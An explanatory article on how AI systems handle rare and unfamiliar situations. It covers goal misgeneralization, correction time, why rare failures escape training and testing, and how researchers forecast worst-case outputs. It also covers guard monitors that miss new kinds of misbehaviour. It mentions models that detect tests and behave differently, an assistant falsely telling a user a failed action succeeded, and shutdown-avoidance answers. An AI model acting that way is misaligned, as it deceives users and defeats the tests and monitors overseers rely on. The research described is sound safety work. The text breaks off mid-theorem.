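# How AI systems behave in rare, high-stakes situations, and whether their objectives can be corrected in time

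## Rare situations, two kinds of failure, and the time to correct them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn how to act from large collections of examples, most of them ordinary, but some of the most important decisions arise in unusual situations. For example, a driverless taxi carrying a passenger may reach a junction where a city-wide power cut, such as San Francisco's in December 2025, has put out all the traffic lights. Cars may be waiting on the other three roads while a pedestrian stands at the kerb.

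One question is whether the car still drives well, detecting the pedestrian and judging the gaps in the traffic. Another is whether it is still pursuing what its *operator* wants. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and answers for it. Suppose the operator wanted the car to cross safely without holding everyone up, but training had left it with the goal of waiting for a green light. On a normal day nobody could tell the difference. In the power cut the car would brake smoothly at the line and stay there until the electricity came back. The third question is whether anyone can step in before the car does something harmful.

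Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in San Francisco, designs its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns. A car may also request a confirmation check before it moves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

### Rare, unfamiliar, or both

A model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs, such as camera images, into outputs, such as a steering command. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the usual way of building one. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the connections between them have adjustable strengths called weights. When the model makes mistakes on training examples, an algorithm changes the weights to make the mistakes smaller. If $e_i$ is the size of the mistake on example $i$, the quantity that training pushes down is the average

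$$\frac{1}{n}\,(e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n).$$

In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions and receives a reward, a number that is high for desirable results and low for undesirable ones. The algorithm raises the average reward. Both methods improve an average over whatever mix of cases the developer supplied. A case where lives are at stake does not automatically count for more in that average; the developer has to arrange that.

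A *rare input* is a case that makes up a very small share of what a system encounters, in training or in use. An *unfamiliar input* is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, where "distribution" means a mix of cases and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix in training and the mix in use, and it can occur without any new kind of case. For example, suppose the traffic lights are out at one junction in ten thousand in the training data, but at one in three on the day of a power cut. The distribution has shifted, even though each junction without working lights looks like ones the system has already encountered.

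A rare situation may still be familiar to an AI system. Junctions with their traffic signals out are rare, but Waymo's cars have a rule for them, and Waymo reports that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. A common situation can also be new to the system, as with the rolling road block that Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A police car joins a California freeway with its lights on and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear debris. Anyone who drives those freeways for long enough will encounter one, but a Waymo car that did so tried to drive past it. Hogan attributes this to the software facing a novel situation, which is plausible, though only Waymo knows what its training data held. A hypothetical case avoids that uncertainty. If a city replaced all its traffic signals overnight with a new design,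 the most common type of junction in town would be one that no car's software had encountered.

If the training data contain a few examples of a rare case, a developer can give those examples extra weight, but this isn't possible for an unfamiliar case because the data contain no examples of it.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

Dictation software that works in a quiet office may produce nonsense on a windy railway platform. This is a *capability failure*, in which the system acts incompetently in a new situation.

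Developers might reward a delivery robot for bringing parcels to customers, but train it only with customers who wait at the front door. On its first real delivery, the robot might then drive past a customer standing at the garden gate, steer around the flower bed, climb the step and leave the parcel on the empty doorstep. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system acts competently in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The standard laboratory example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent (a system that chooses actions) ran past the coin it had been trained to collect.

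"Going to the front door" is a *proxy goal*, one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but not everywhere else. The customer at the gate is a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result than pursuing the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses these ideas to identify the most worrying kind of distribution shift, in which the share of distinguishing cases rises from very close to zero in training ($\alpha$) to very close to one in use ($\beta$). Training with so few distinguishing cases does little to teach the system the intended goal, and the mistake then shows up nearly everywhere in use. A crisis can raise the share of distinguishing cases this much in a day.

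The word "goal" needs some care when the thing that has it is a network of weights. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by behaviour. Developers train an agent on a reward $R$, the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, after a shift, the agent earns little of $R$ because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward $R'$. To make "appears" precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded stretch of behaviour $\tau$. One treats the system as pursuing some goal and averages over the candidates:

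$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is how plausible each goal was beforehand. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, does the same sum over "devices", meaning fixed ways of behaving that optimise nothing. If the intended reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average the larger of the two, the system has the wrong goal. By the same reasoning, low reward with $p_{\text{dev}}$ larger points to a capability failure.

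This is more a definition than a working test. The answer depends on which candidate goals are listed, and one natural way of computing $p(\tau \mid R)$, training an agent on each candidate goal and recording what it does, is intractable in practice. Everyday cases can be just as hard to classify. The taxi that never leaves the dark junction may have learned to wait for green, or its software may have failed to make sense of unlit signals, and watching one car at one junction isn't enough to tell which.

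It is still worth trying to find out which kind of failure has occurred, because the remedies differ. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans with one learned part that predicts what each action will lead to and another that scores the predicted results. Improving poor predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the scoring is systematically off, better predictions can make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, better maps and wheels would only get the robot's parcel to the empty doorstep sooner. Its developers need training cases in which the customer stands somewhere else, so that pursuing the proxy goal is no longer rewarded.

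Langosco and colleagues also argue that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while incompetence causes only accidents. This is persuasive for very capable systems with wide powers, but at a road junction an accident is also a serious failure.

A developer can also give a model the wrong goal directly. If the delivery company had rewarded the robot for leaving parcels on doorsteps, the robot would have learned to do exactly that. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which the model learns the wrong general lesson from its training data.

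### Stopping, overriding and retraining

People can correct a system at three levels. *Stopping* halts it. *Overriding* replaces one decision and leaves the system running, as when a remote worker tells the waiting taxi to go now. *Retraining* changes the system's learned objective by adjusting its weights using new examples or rewards.

European law already requires the first two. Under the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them, as appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". Halting on the spot is not always the safest choice. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers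 had to swerve around them, Fortune (2025) reported. A *safe default state* is what a system does when it cannot continue and no person has answered, which for a car usually means pulling over.

Retraining happens on a different timescale. Bengio and colleagues say the first and largest stage of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months; later adjustments need less computing power but a lot of human labour. Ordinary software fixes, which may or may not involve retraining, also take time. On 20 November 2026 Waymo announced two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It had finished one update two weeks earlier, for junctions where police direct traffic by hand, but was still working on the remedy for closed freeway lanes. A finished update may not fix the problem. US regulators are investigating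 whether an earlier one failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, since most of the violations came after the company said the remedy was in place.

When a crisis leaves only minutes or seconds, people can correct what the system does, but its objective stays the same. An override gets a driverless taxi across one junction, but if the taxi has learned to wait for green, somebody will have to override it again at the next one.

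Successfully stopping an AI system may not reverse what it has done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that *rollbacks*, which undo changes a system has made, may be impossible when an action is irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that once the effects have spread into other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier damage in place.

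### Correction time and the time budget

A correction works only if the *correction time* is shorter than the *time budget*. The correction time is how long it takes for people to notice the problem, decide what to do, and act, and for the action to take effect. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible harm.

Chemical engineers have designed plants around this comparison for years. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, break the operator's part into "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act" and require the whole sequence to take less than the "process safety time", their counterpart of the time budget. They first estimate that time with a simple division:

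$$\text{time available} = \frac{\text{value at which harm occurs} - \text{value at which the alarm sounds}}{\text{rate of change}}$$

The value might be a temperature, a pressure or the level of liquid in a tank. For an alarm to count as a safety layer in its own right, the cited industry guideline recommends allowing the operator at least 20 to 30 minutes.

The fourth step, taking effect, is the easiest to forget. *Operator Response Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, measures time only up to the moment when action is required to prevent the consequences, which has to come before the harm itself. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, counts the equipment that carries out the operator's action as part of the alarm function, along with the sensor, the alarm and the operator's response.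 A valve that takes five minutes to close therefore uses five minutes of the available time.

The same division works for a car. Say it is travelling at 10 metres per second, 60 metres from a crossing with people on it, when its software first misreads the scene. The time budget is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 seconds. A remote worker needs 4 seconds to notice, 2 to decide and 1 to press the button, and the brakes need another 2 to bring the car to rest. That makes 9 seconds, and the car is on the crossing before the worker has pressed anything. Now let the car stop at the line by itself and ask before it goes. Standing there does harm only slowly, perhaps after two minutes, when the queue behind it blocks an ambulance, and a 9-second answer fits easily. It stops fitting if twenty cars ask the same worker at once: at 9 seconds each, the last car waits three minutes. (All these figures are invented.)

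Correcting a failure takes more than speed. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a person can intervene only if they have authority, relevant skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and an available action that addresses the risk. A worker without permission to move the car can't correct the problem, however quickly they react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) separates two ways in which control over AI agents breaks down. In "no timely intervention", the failure is visible, but people have no meaningful chance to stop the action before it takes effect. In "intervention or handoff failure", somebody tries to stop, override or take over from the agent, but the attempt does not restore human control. A faster operator may help with the first kind of failure, but not with the second if, for example, the stop button is disconnected.

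Designers can also automate the first response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that automated limits and precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the problem. But somebody still has to choose the limits in advance, which means guessing what the emergency will look like.

### Why evidence is scarce

Rare events provide few observations, and nobody is allowed to stage the worst of them with real passengers or patients. Testing beforehand makes up for only part of this missing data. Many systems work in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, which have too many possible scenarios for developers to anticipate and test. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. Recent language models can also show *evaluation awareness*, meaning that a model identifies its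 situation as a test, correctly or not. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test is poor evidence of how it would behave in a real emergency.

Several kinds of evidence are still available. In theoretical work, researchers derive from stated assumptions when a wrong objective can survive training and when a system should wait for a person. They also compare models' predictions with recorded events more extreme than any in the training data, such as record-breaking weather. In experiments on trained agents, they change a small artificial world after training and watch where the agent goes. They also place language models in simulated emergencies where nobody can get hurt. Other researchers measure how long human operators take to resume control from an automated system, or observe robotaxis and hospital alarms in ordinary and extraordinary use. Investigators reconstruct failures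 in incident reports, including cases in which software acted faster than the people in charge of it could respond.

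## Why rare inputs are poorly learned and poorly tested

Suppose one input in a thousand is rare, and a model gets 40% of the rare inputs wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

$$0.001 \times 40\% + 0.999 \times 1\% = 1.039\%.$$

Removing every error on the rare inputs would lower the average error rate by 0.04 percentage points. Halving the errors on common inputs would lower it by about 0.5 points, and the model would still get 40% of rare inputs wrong. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, and common inputs account for 96% of that error here, so they dominate the adjustments. The same averaging leaves large language models liable to highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes.

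Rare facts are convenient for measuring the effect because researchers can test models on hundreds of thousands of them. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available language models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times, in Arabic and in English. A fact counted as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's valid answers were right. Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth of facts, judged by page views, the unknown share was at least 58% for every model.

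The models also tended to lack the same facts. For two models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to either. Much of this overlap is due to chance, because both sets of unknown facts are very large, and it was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would give. Whatever its cause, the overlap means that a second company's model usually can't catch the first one's mistakes about rare facts.

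Larger models answer obscure questions more accurately, but the improvement with size is slow. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within measurement error. On the most obscure tier, the strongest models scored only 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

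These figures probably overstate how badly models handle rare situations, because an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, can't be worked out from general knowledge. A model has either stored it or not. But a driver who has never seen an unlit traffic light can still work out what to do from general knowledge of junctions. Li also distinguishes facts, which take up storage, from skills such as reasoning, which newer models fit into fewer weights. The next two problems affect both.

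### Shortcuts and underspecification

A *shortcut feature* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a standard set of test images, most of the training pictures show water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. A model can score well by looking at the background, and it will then misclassify a duck in a wood. The pictures that would teach it to look at the bird are the ones with the "wrong" background, and they are rare, so the arithmetic of average error works against them. (A proxy goal is the same kind of mistake in what a system pursues.)

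Making the model bigger doesn't reliably fix this. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested ordinary image classifiers of several sizes on data that differed from their training data. Larger classifiers did no better on Waterbirds or on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals. On a set of satellite images, only the first increase in size helped. Classifiers that learn what each category looks like, rather than only how to tell the categories apart, were more robust, and their size did not explain the difference.

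A related problem is *underspecification*, which means that many models fit the training data equally well and differ elsewhere. Consider a much simplified car that decides whether to brake from two signals. Let $r$ be 1 if the light ahead is red and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if the car in front has stopped and 0 otherwise. The car brakes if the score

$$s = w\,r + (1-w)\,c$$

is above one half, where training sets the weight $w$ somewhere between 0 and 1. If $r$ and $c$ agree in every training example, then $s$ equals both of them whatever $w$ is, and every value of $w$ gives a perfect record. In a power cut the light is dark, so $r = 0$. The car in front has stopped, so $c = 1$, and the score is $1 - w$. With $w = 0.2$ the car brakes, and with $w = 0.8$ it drives into the car in front. Which value it ends up with depends on accidents of training, such as the random numbers the weights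 started from. Another million ordinary journeys would not settle the matter, and neither would a test made up of ordinary journeys.

Researchers have tried to predict how well a model will do on shifted data, which differs from its training data, without first collecting the correct answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that one such method became less reliable as image corruption became more severe, though many methods worked well on other strongly shifted datasets. We may not know in advance which kind of shift a crisis will bring, so we may not know whether to trust these predictions.

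### Why confidence stays high

One might hope that a model would at least report low confidence on an unfamiliar input. Often it doesn't, and the reason lies partly in how a classifier computes its confidence. Say it has to choose between two road signs, "stop" and "give way". It computes a score for each, and if the stop sign's score is higher by $z$, its confidence in "stop" is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

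A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Suppose the classifier's next input is a circus poster larger and redder than any stop sign in the training data. If redness raises the score for "stop", extreme redness may raise it to an extreme value. The two percentages have to add up to 100, so the classifier cannot output "neither". The training data contained no posters, so training never penalised the classifier for being confident about them.

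Current image and language models still make high-confidence predictions on inputs unlike their training data, according to *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026). Training a second model to estimate how probable an image is, and distrusting the improbable ones, can fail badly as a remedy. In one comparison the paper reports, a model trained this way on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the familiar photographs about nine times in ten.

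Language models express doubt inconsistently. When the Llama model in the study by Aijaz and colleagues lacked a fact, it hedged 51.5% of the time in Arabic and 5.0% of the time in English. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity just before it began its answer, separated known from unknown facts much more reliably. Given one of each, it ranked the two correctly 95% of the time for Llama and 89% to 92% for two larger models. So a model's internal activity often contains information about the limits of its knowledge that its answer leaves out.

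### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the same idea. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, $z$, before it produces an output. Barkley and colleagues recorded these lists for familiar inputs, computed their average $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how they vary, and scored each new input by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu).$$

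The detector measures an input's distance from the average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs seldom vary. It needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. A more elaborate detector performed about as well on large models and took 5.4 milliseconds per input, so detection need not take long.

Larger networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images. On fairly easy tests, the chance that an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one rose from 97.7% with the smallest network to 99.1% with the largest. On harder tests, in which the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, it rose from 70.7% to 88.7%, which still left about one pair in nine in the wrong order.

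Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs produces mostly false alarms when those inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. If 100 out of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

Detecting that an input is unfamiliar also differs from detecting that something has gone wrong. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, studied guard models, which classify whether an AI assistant behaved safely in a conversation. To ensure that some failures would be new to the guards, they trained their own on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, such as telling the user that a failed action had succeeded. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would trigger an alarm.

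The guard caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it was trained on, but an average of only 39% across the seven new kinds. Adding a Mahalanobis detector raised that average to 45%. Results were uneven across the new kinds. For conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code, the guard alone caught none and the combination caught under 2%.

But the combined monitor also raised false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, it flagged 98% of them. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut that to 8% without reducing the number of failures it caught. This is encouraging for kinds of novelty that developers can foresee. In an unforeseen emergency, though, many harmless inputs may be unfamiliar, and the monitor would then flood its operators with false alarms when they had the least time to read them.

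### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Larger models handle unfamiliar inputs better in some respects. Every monitor that Feng and colleagues compared in this way improved as the underlying model grew from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, although a small guard with a detector matched or beat a guard more than 20 times its size that had no detector. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives that, for a simplified kind of language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt, the size of the shift it can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. Experiments on 21 real models were consistent with this, though returns diminished in very deep ones.

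Other results are less favourable. In Aijaz and colleagues' study, a model with 2.6 times as many weights as a smaller one in the same family reliably answered nearly twice as many of the rare facts, but at least 80% remained unknown. Asking a model to reason for longer helped little, since at least 98.8% of the reasoning text on unknown facts led up to a wrong answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that, among models that read images and text together, small changes to an image flipped larger models' answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that scaling has improved average performance, but failures on infrequent knowledge persist.

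Most of these measurements come from models much smaller than today's strongest, so they may understate what the best systems can do. But the arithmetic at the start of this section also applies to larger models. They make fewer errors on both common and rare inputs, but unless the developer intervenes, training still gains more from the common ones.

### What a clean test record allows

If training leaves rare failures behind, testing ought to find them. Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the same mix. The chance that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

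$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in a thousand, which allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The tests just cannot tell.

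*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to the public sets of harmful requests that developers use to check whether a model refuses. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests. The largest set in the paper has 2,100 requests, and a perfect score on it is still consistent with a harmful-answer rate of 0.14%.

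Random tests provide weaker evidence about the rare inputs themselves. If one input in a thousand is rare, 3,000 random tests will include about three rare inputs. If a system passes all three, the upper bound on its failure rate for rare inputs is still $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%. The system from the start of this section, which fails on 40% of rare inputs, would pass all three more than a fifth of the time. Testers can get much better evidence by deliberately selecting rare inputs, but only if someone has thought of them.

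Developers' published results do not always include enough information for even this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero failure counts in documents from AI companies. One count came from repeated attempts at a single task, and thirty attempts at one task provide less evidence about other tasks than one attempt at each of thirty tasks. A reported 0% cannot yield a bound without the number of tests, and it may be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

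### Forecasting the worst query

Companies test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the released models receive billions. Events that nobody saw in development are therefore likely to become prominent in use, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Testing on billions of queries is impractical, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to extrapolate from small tests.

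The forecast starts from the observation that language models generate text partly at random, so a query that fails to draw out a harmful answer today may succeed on another attempt. A single pass or fail therefore doesn't show how likely the query is to produce a harmful answer.

1. For each of $m$ test queries, measure the *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. One can ask the same query many times and count. It is cheaper to compute the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model, and most of the experiments did this.
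2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A probability of one in a million becomes about −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, and 50% becomes 0.4.
3. Keep the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the fraction $S$ of all queries that would score higher. For the top score out of 1,000, this is about one in 1,000.
4. Plot $\ln S$ against the score and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
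5. For a deployment of $n$ queries, find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and reversing step 2 turns this back into a probability, $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

As an invented example, suppose the line passes through a probability of 1% at one query in 1,000, with a slope of −2. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the formula gives the worst query a probability of 63%. No query in the test worked more than occasionally, but the formula predicts that someone in deployment will find one that works more often than not.

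The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the tail fraction falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that pattern here, but it is still an assumption, and ten points from a small test provide only a limited check.

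They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method would be usually close but sometimes very wrong. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. It did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its estimates of the worst-case probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

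### Making rare failures common enough to count

Step 1 takes the most work if one wants the probability of *any* harmful answer rather than of one particular wording. A single attempt can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

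To avoid so many attempts they used *importance sampling*, which means drawing samples from a source where the rare event is common and then correcting for the change. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which makes harmful answers more likely. They drew $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from this version and estimated the original model's risk as

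$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the correction. Suppose each harmful answer is a thousand times likelier from the unsafe version. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, each counts as a thousandth, and the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to see a handful of cases.

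The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and depends on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. A more recent method, from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that look likely to turn harmful.

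Angell and colleagues also rewrote each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request to Phi-4, a change of wording raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. A test that uses only one phrasing of each request can therefore misjudge the risk in ordinary use by several orders of magnitude. However, the researchers could use estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to reliably predict the worst case among the other 70%.

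Engineers apply the same correction to physical machines. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a car following another at a distance. Most combinations of speed and distance are safe, so most random tests are wasted. The engineers train an approximate model that takes little compute to find the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, run many of the tests near it, and weight each result by how often that combination would occur in normal driving. They still draw some tests from normal driving, in case the model misplaces the boundary.

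### Training a model to fail predictably

The straight-line forecast can also go wrong because of the shape of the tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from a small test set, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. Another comes from the true tail curving away from the line, in either direction. The most dangerous part arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set happens to lack. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast is too low.

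They found this in real conversations. They took prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

They retrained the model instead of improving the forecast. During training they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, used the test part to forecast the deployment part, and adjusted the weights to shrink the error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In a second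 experiment, where an agent crossed a grid that occasionally contained many traps, training cut the error by a factor of 14.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming reliably bad. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that worked by raising an input's risk, and the worst-case risk then fell sharply in both experiments. A version that changed the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic prompts to about a third. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights, and most of the tasks were artificial, so it is too early to say whether the method would work on a leading commercial system.

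### When use stops resembling the test

All these calculations assume that a system in use receives the same mix of inputs as in testing, only more of them. Jones and colleagues say they did not study cases where the mix changes. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, which is reasonable for a chatbot in ordinary use.

A crisis makes rare inputs more common. The system from the start of this section errs on 40% of rare inputs and 1% of the rest. If rare inputs rose from one in a thousand to one in three, its overall error rate would go from 1.039% to 14%, even though the system hadn't changed. An operations team that deals with ten errors an hour on a normal day would face about 135. The errors would also arrive together, because the same power cut reaches every car in the city, and this violates the rule of three's assumption that errors are independent.

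If testers know the new mix, they can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sorts test cases into classes and reweights the results to match how often each class should occur in use. In the example, with three rare tests among 3,000, each rare test would count about 333 times as much as before, and the three together would make up a third of the result. Reweighting cannot give any weight to a class with no tests.

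Importance sampling has a subtler version of the same weakness. It weights each failure by how likely the situation is in normal operation. If the engineers' model of normal operation gives a city-wide power cut a probability close to zero, any failure they find in one will count for almost nothing, however severe. DNV acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the assumed operating conditions are appropriate.

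When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password game's test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the straight-line forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two mixes of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. Checking that this month's traffic looks like last month's therefore gives little assurance about this month's worst query.

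Training on the same mismatched split corrected the forecast almost completely, but this required samples of the harsher prompts. Before a real emergency, a developer would have to get such samples from past emergencies or from simulation, and a simulation can include only what its designers have thought of.

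## Theory of how a wrong objective survives training

Averaging leaves a model with errors on rare inputs, and for the same reason it can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove two theorems about this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The first gives a condition under which ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal. The second shows that another kind of training, in its ideal form, cannot produce such an agent.

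The running example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. The distinguishing cases are the mazes with the cheese somewhere else, except for a few in which the mouse has to pass the cheese on its way to the corner.

### Regret

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the average score, between 0 and 1, that policy $\pi$ earns in maze $\theta$ under the intended goal. The policy's *regret* in that maze is its shortfall from the best achievable score:

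$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

If the best policy scores 0.9 in a maze and a mouse that heads for the corner scores 0.1, the mouse's regret is 0.8. If a wall seals off the cheese, no policy can score anything, so every policy has a regret of zero. A policy's regret over a mix of mazes is its average regret across them.

The theorems also use $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the shares of distinguishing cases in training and in use, with $\beta$ the larger, and two new numbers:

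- $C$ is the loss that such a case can bring. In each distinguishing case, at least one way of pursuing the proxy goal perfectly has a regret of more than $C$.
- $\varepsilon$ is the training tolerance. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so the theory assumes only that it ends somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

In every other case, any perfect way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a perfect way of pursuing the intended one, so training on those cases never penalises the proxy goal. The definition of $C$ includes the words "at least one way" to allow for ties. Two routes to the corner may be equally short, and a mouse that happens to take the one past the cheese is not penalised.

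### How the proxy goal passes as nearly optimal

Theorem 1 concerns the usual method, which maximises the average score over a fixed mix of training cases. It states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and satisfies both

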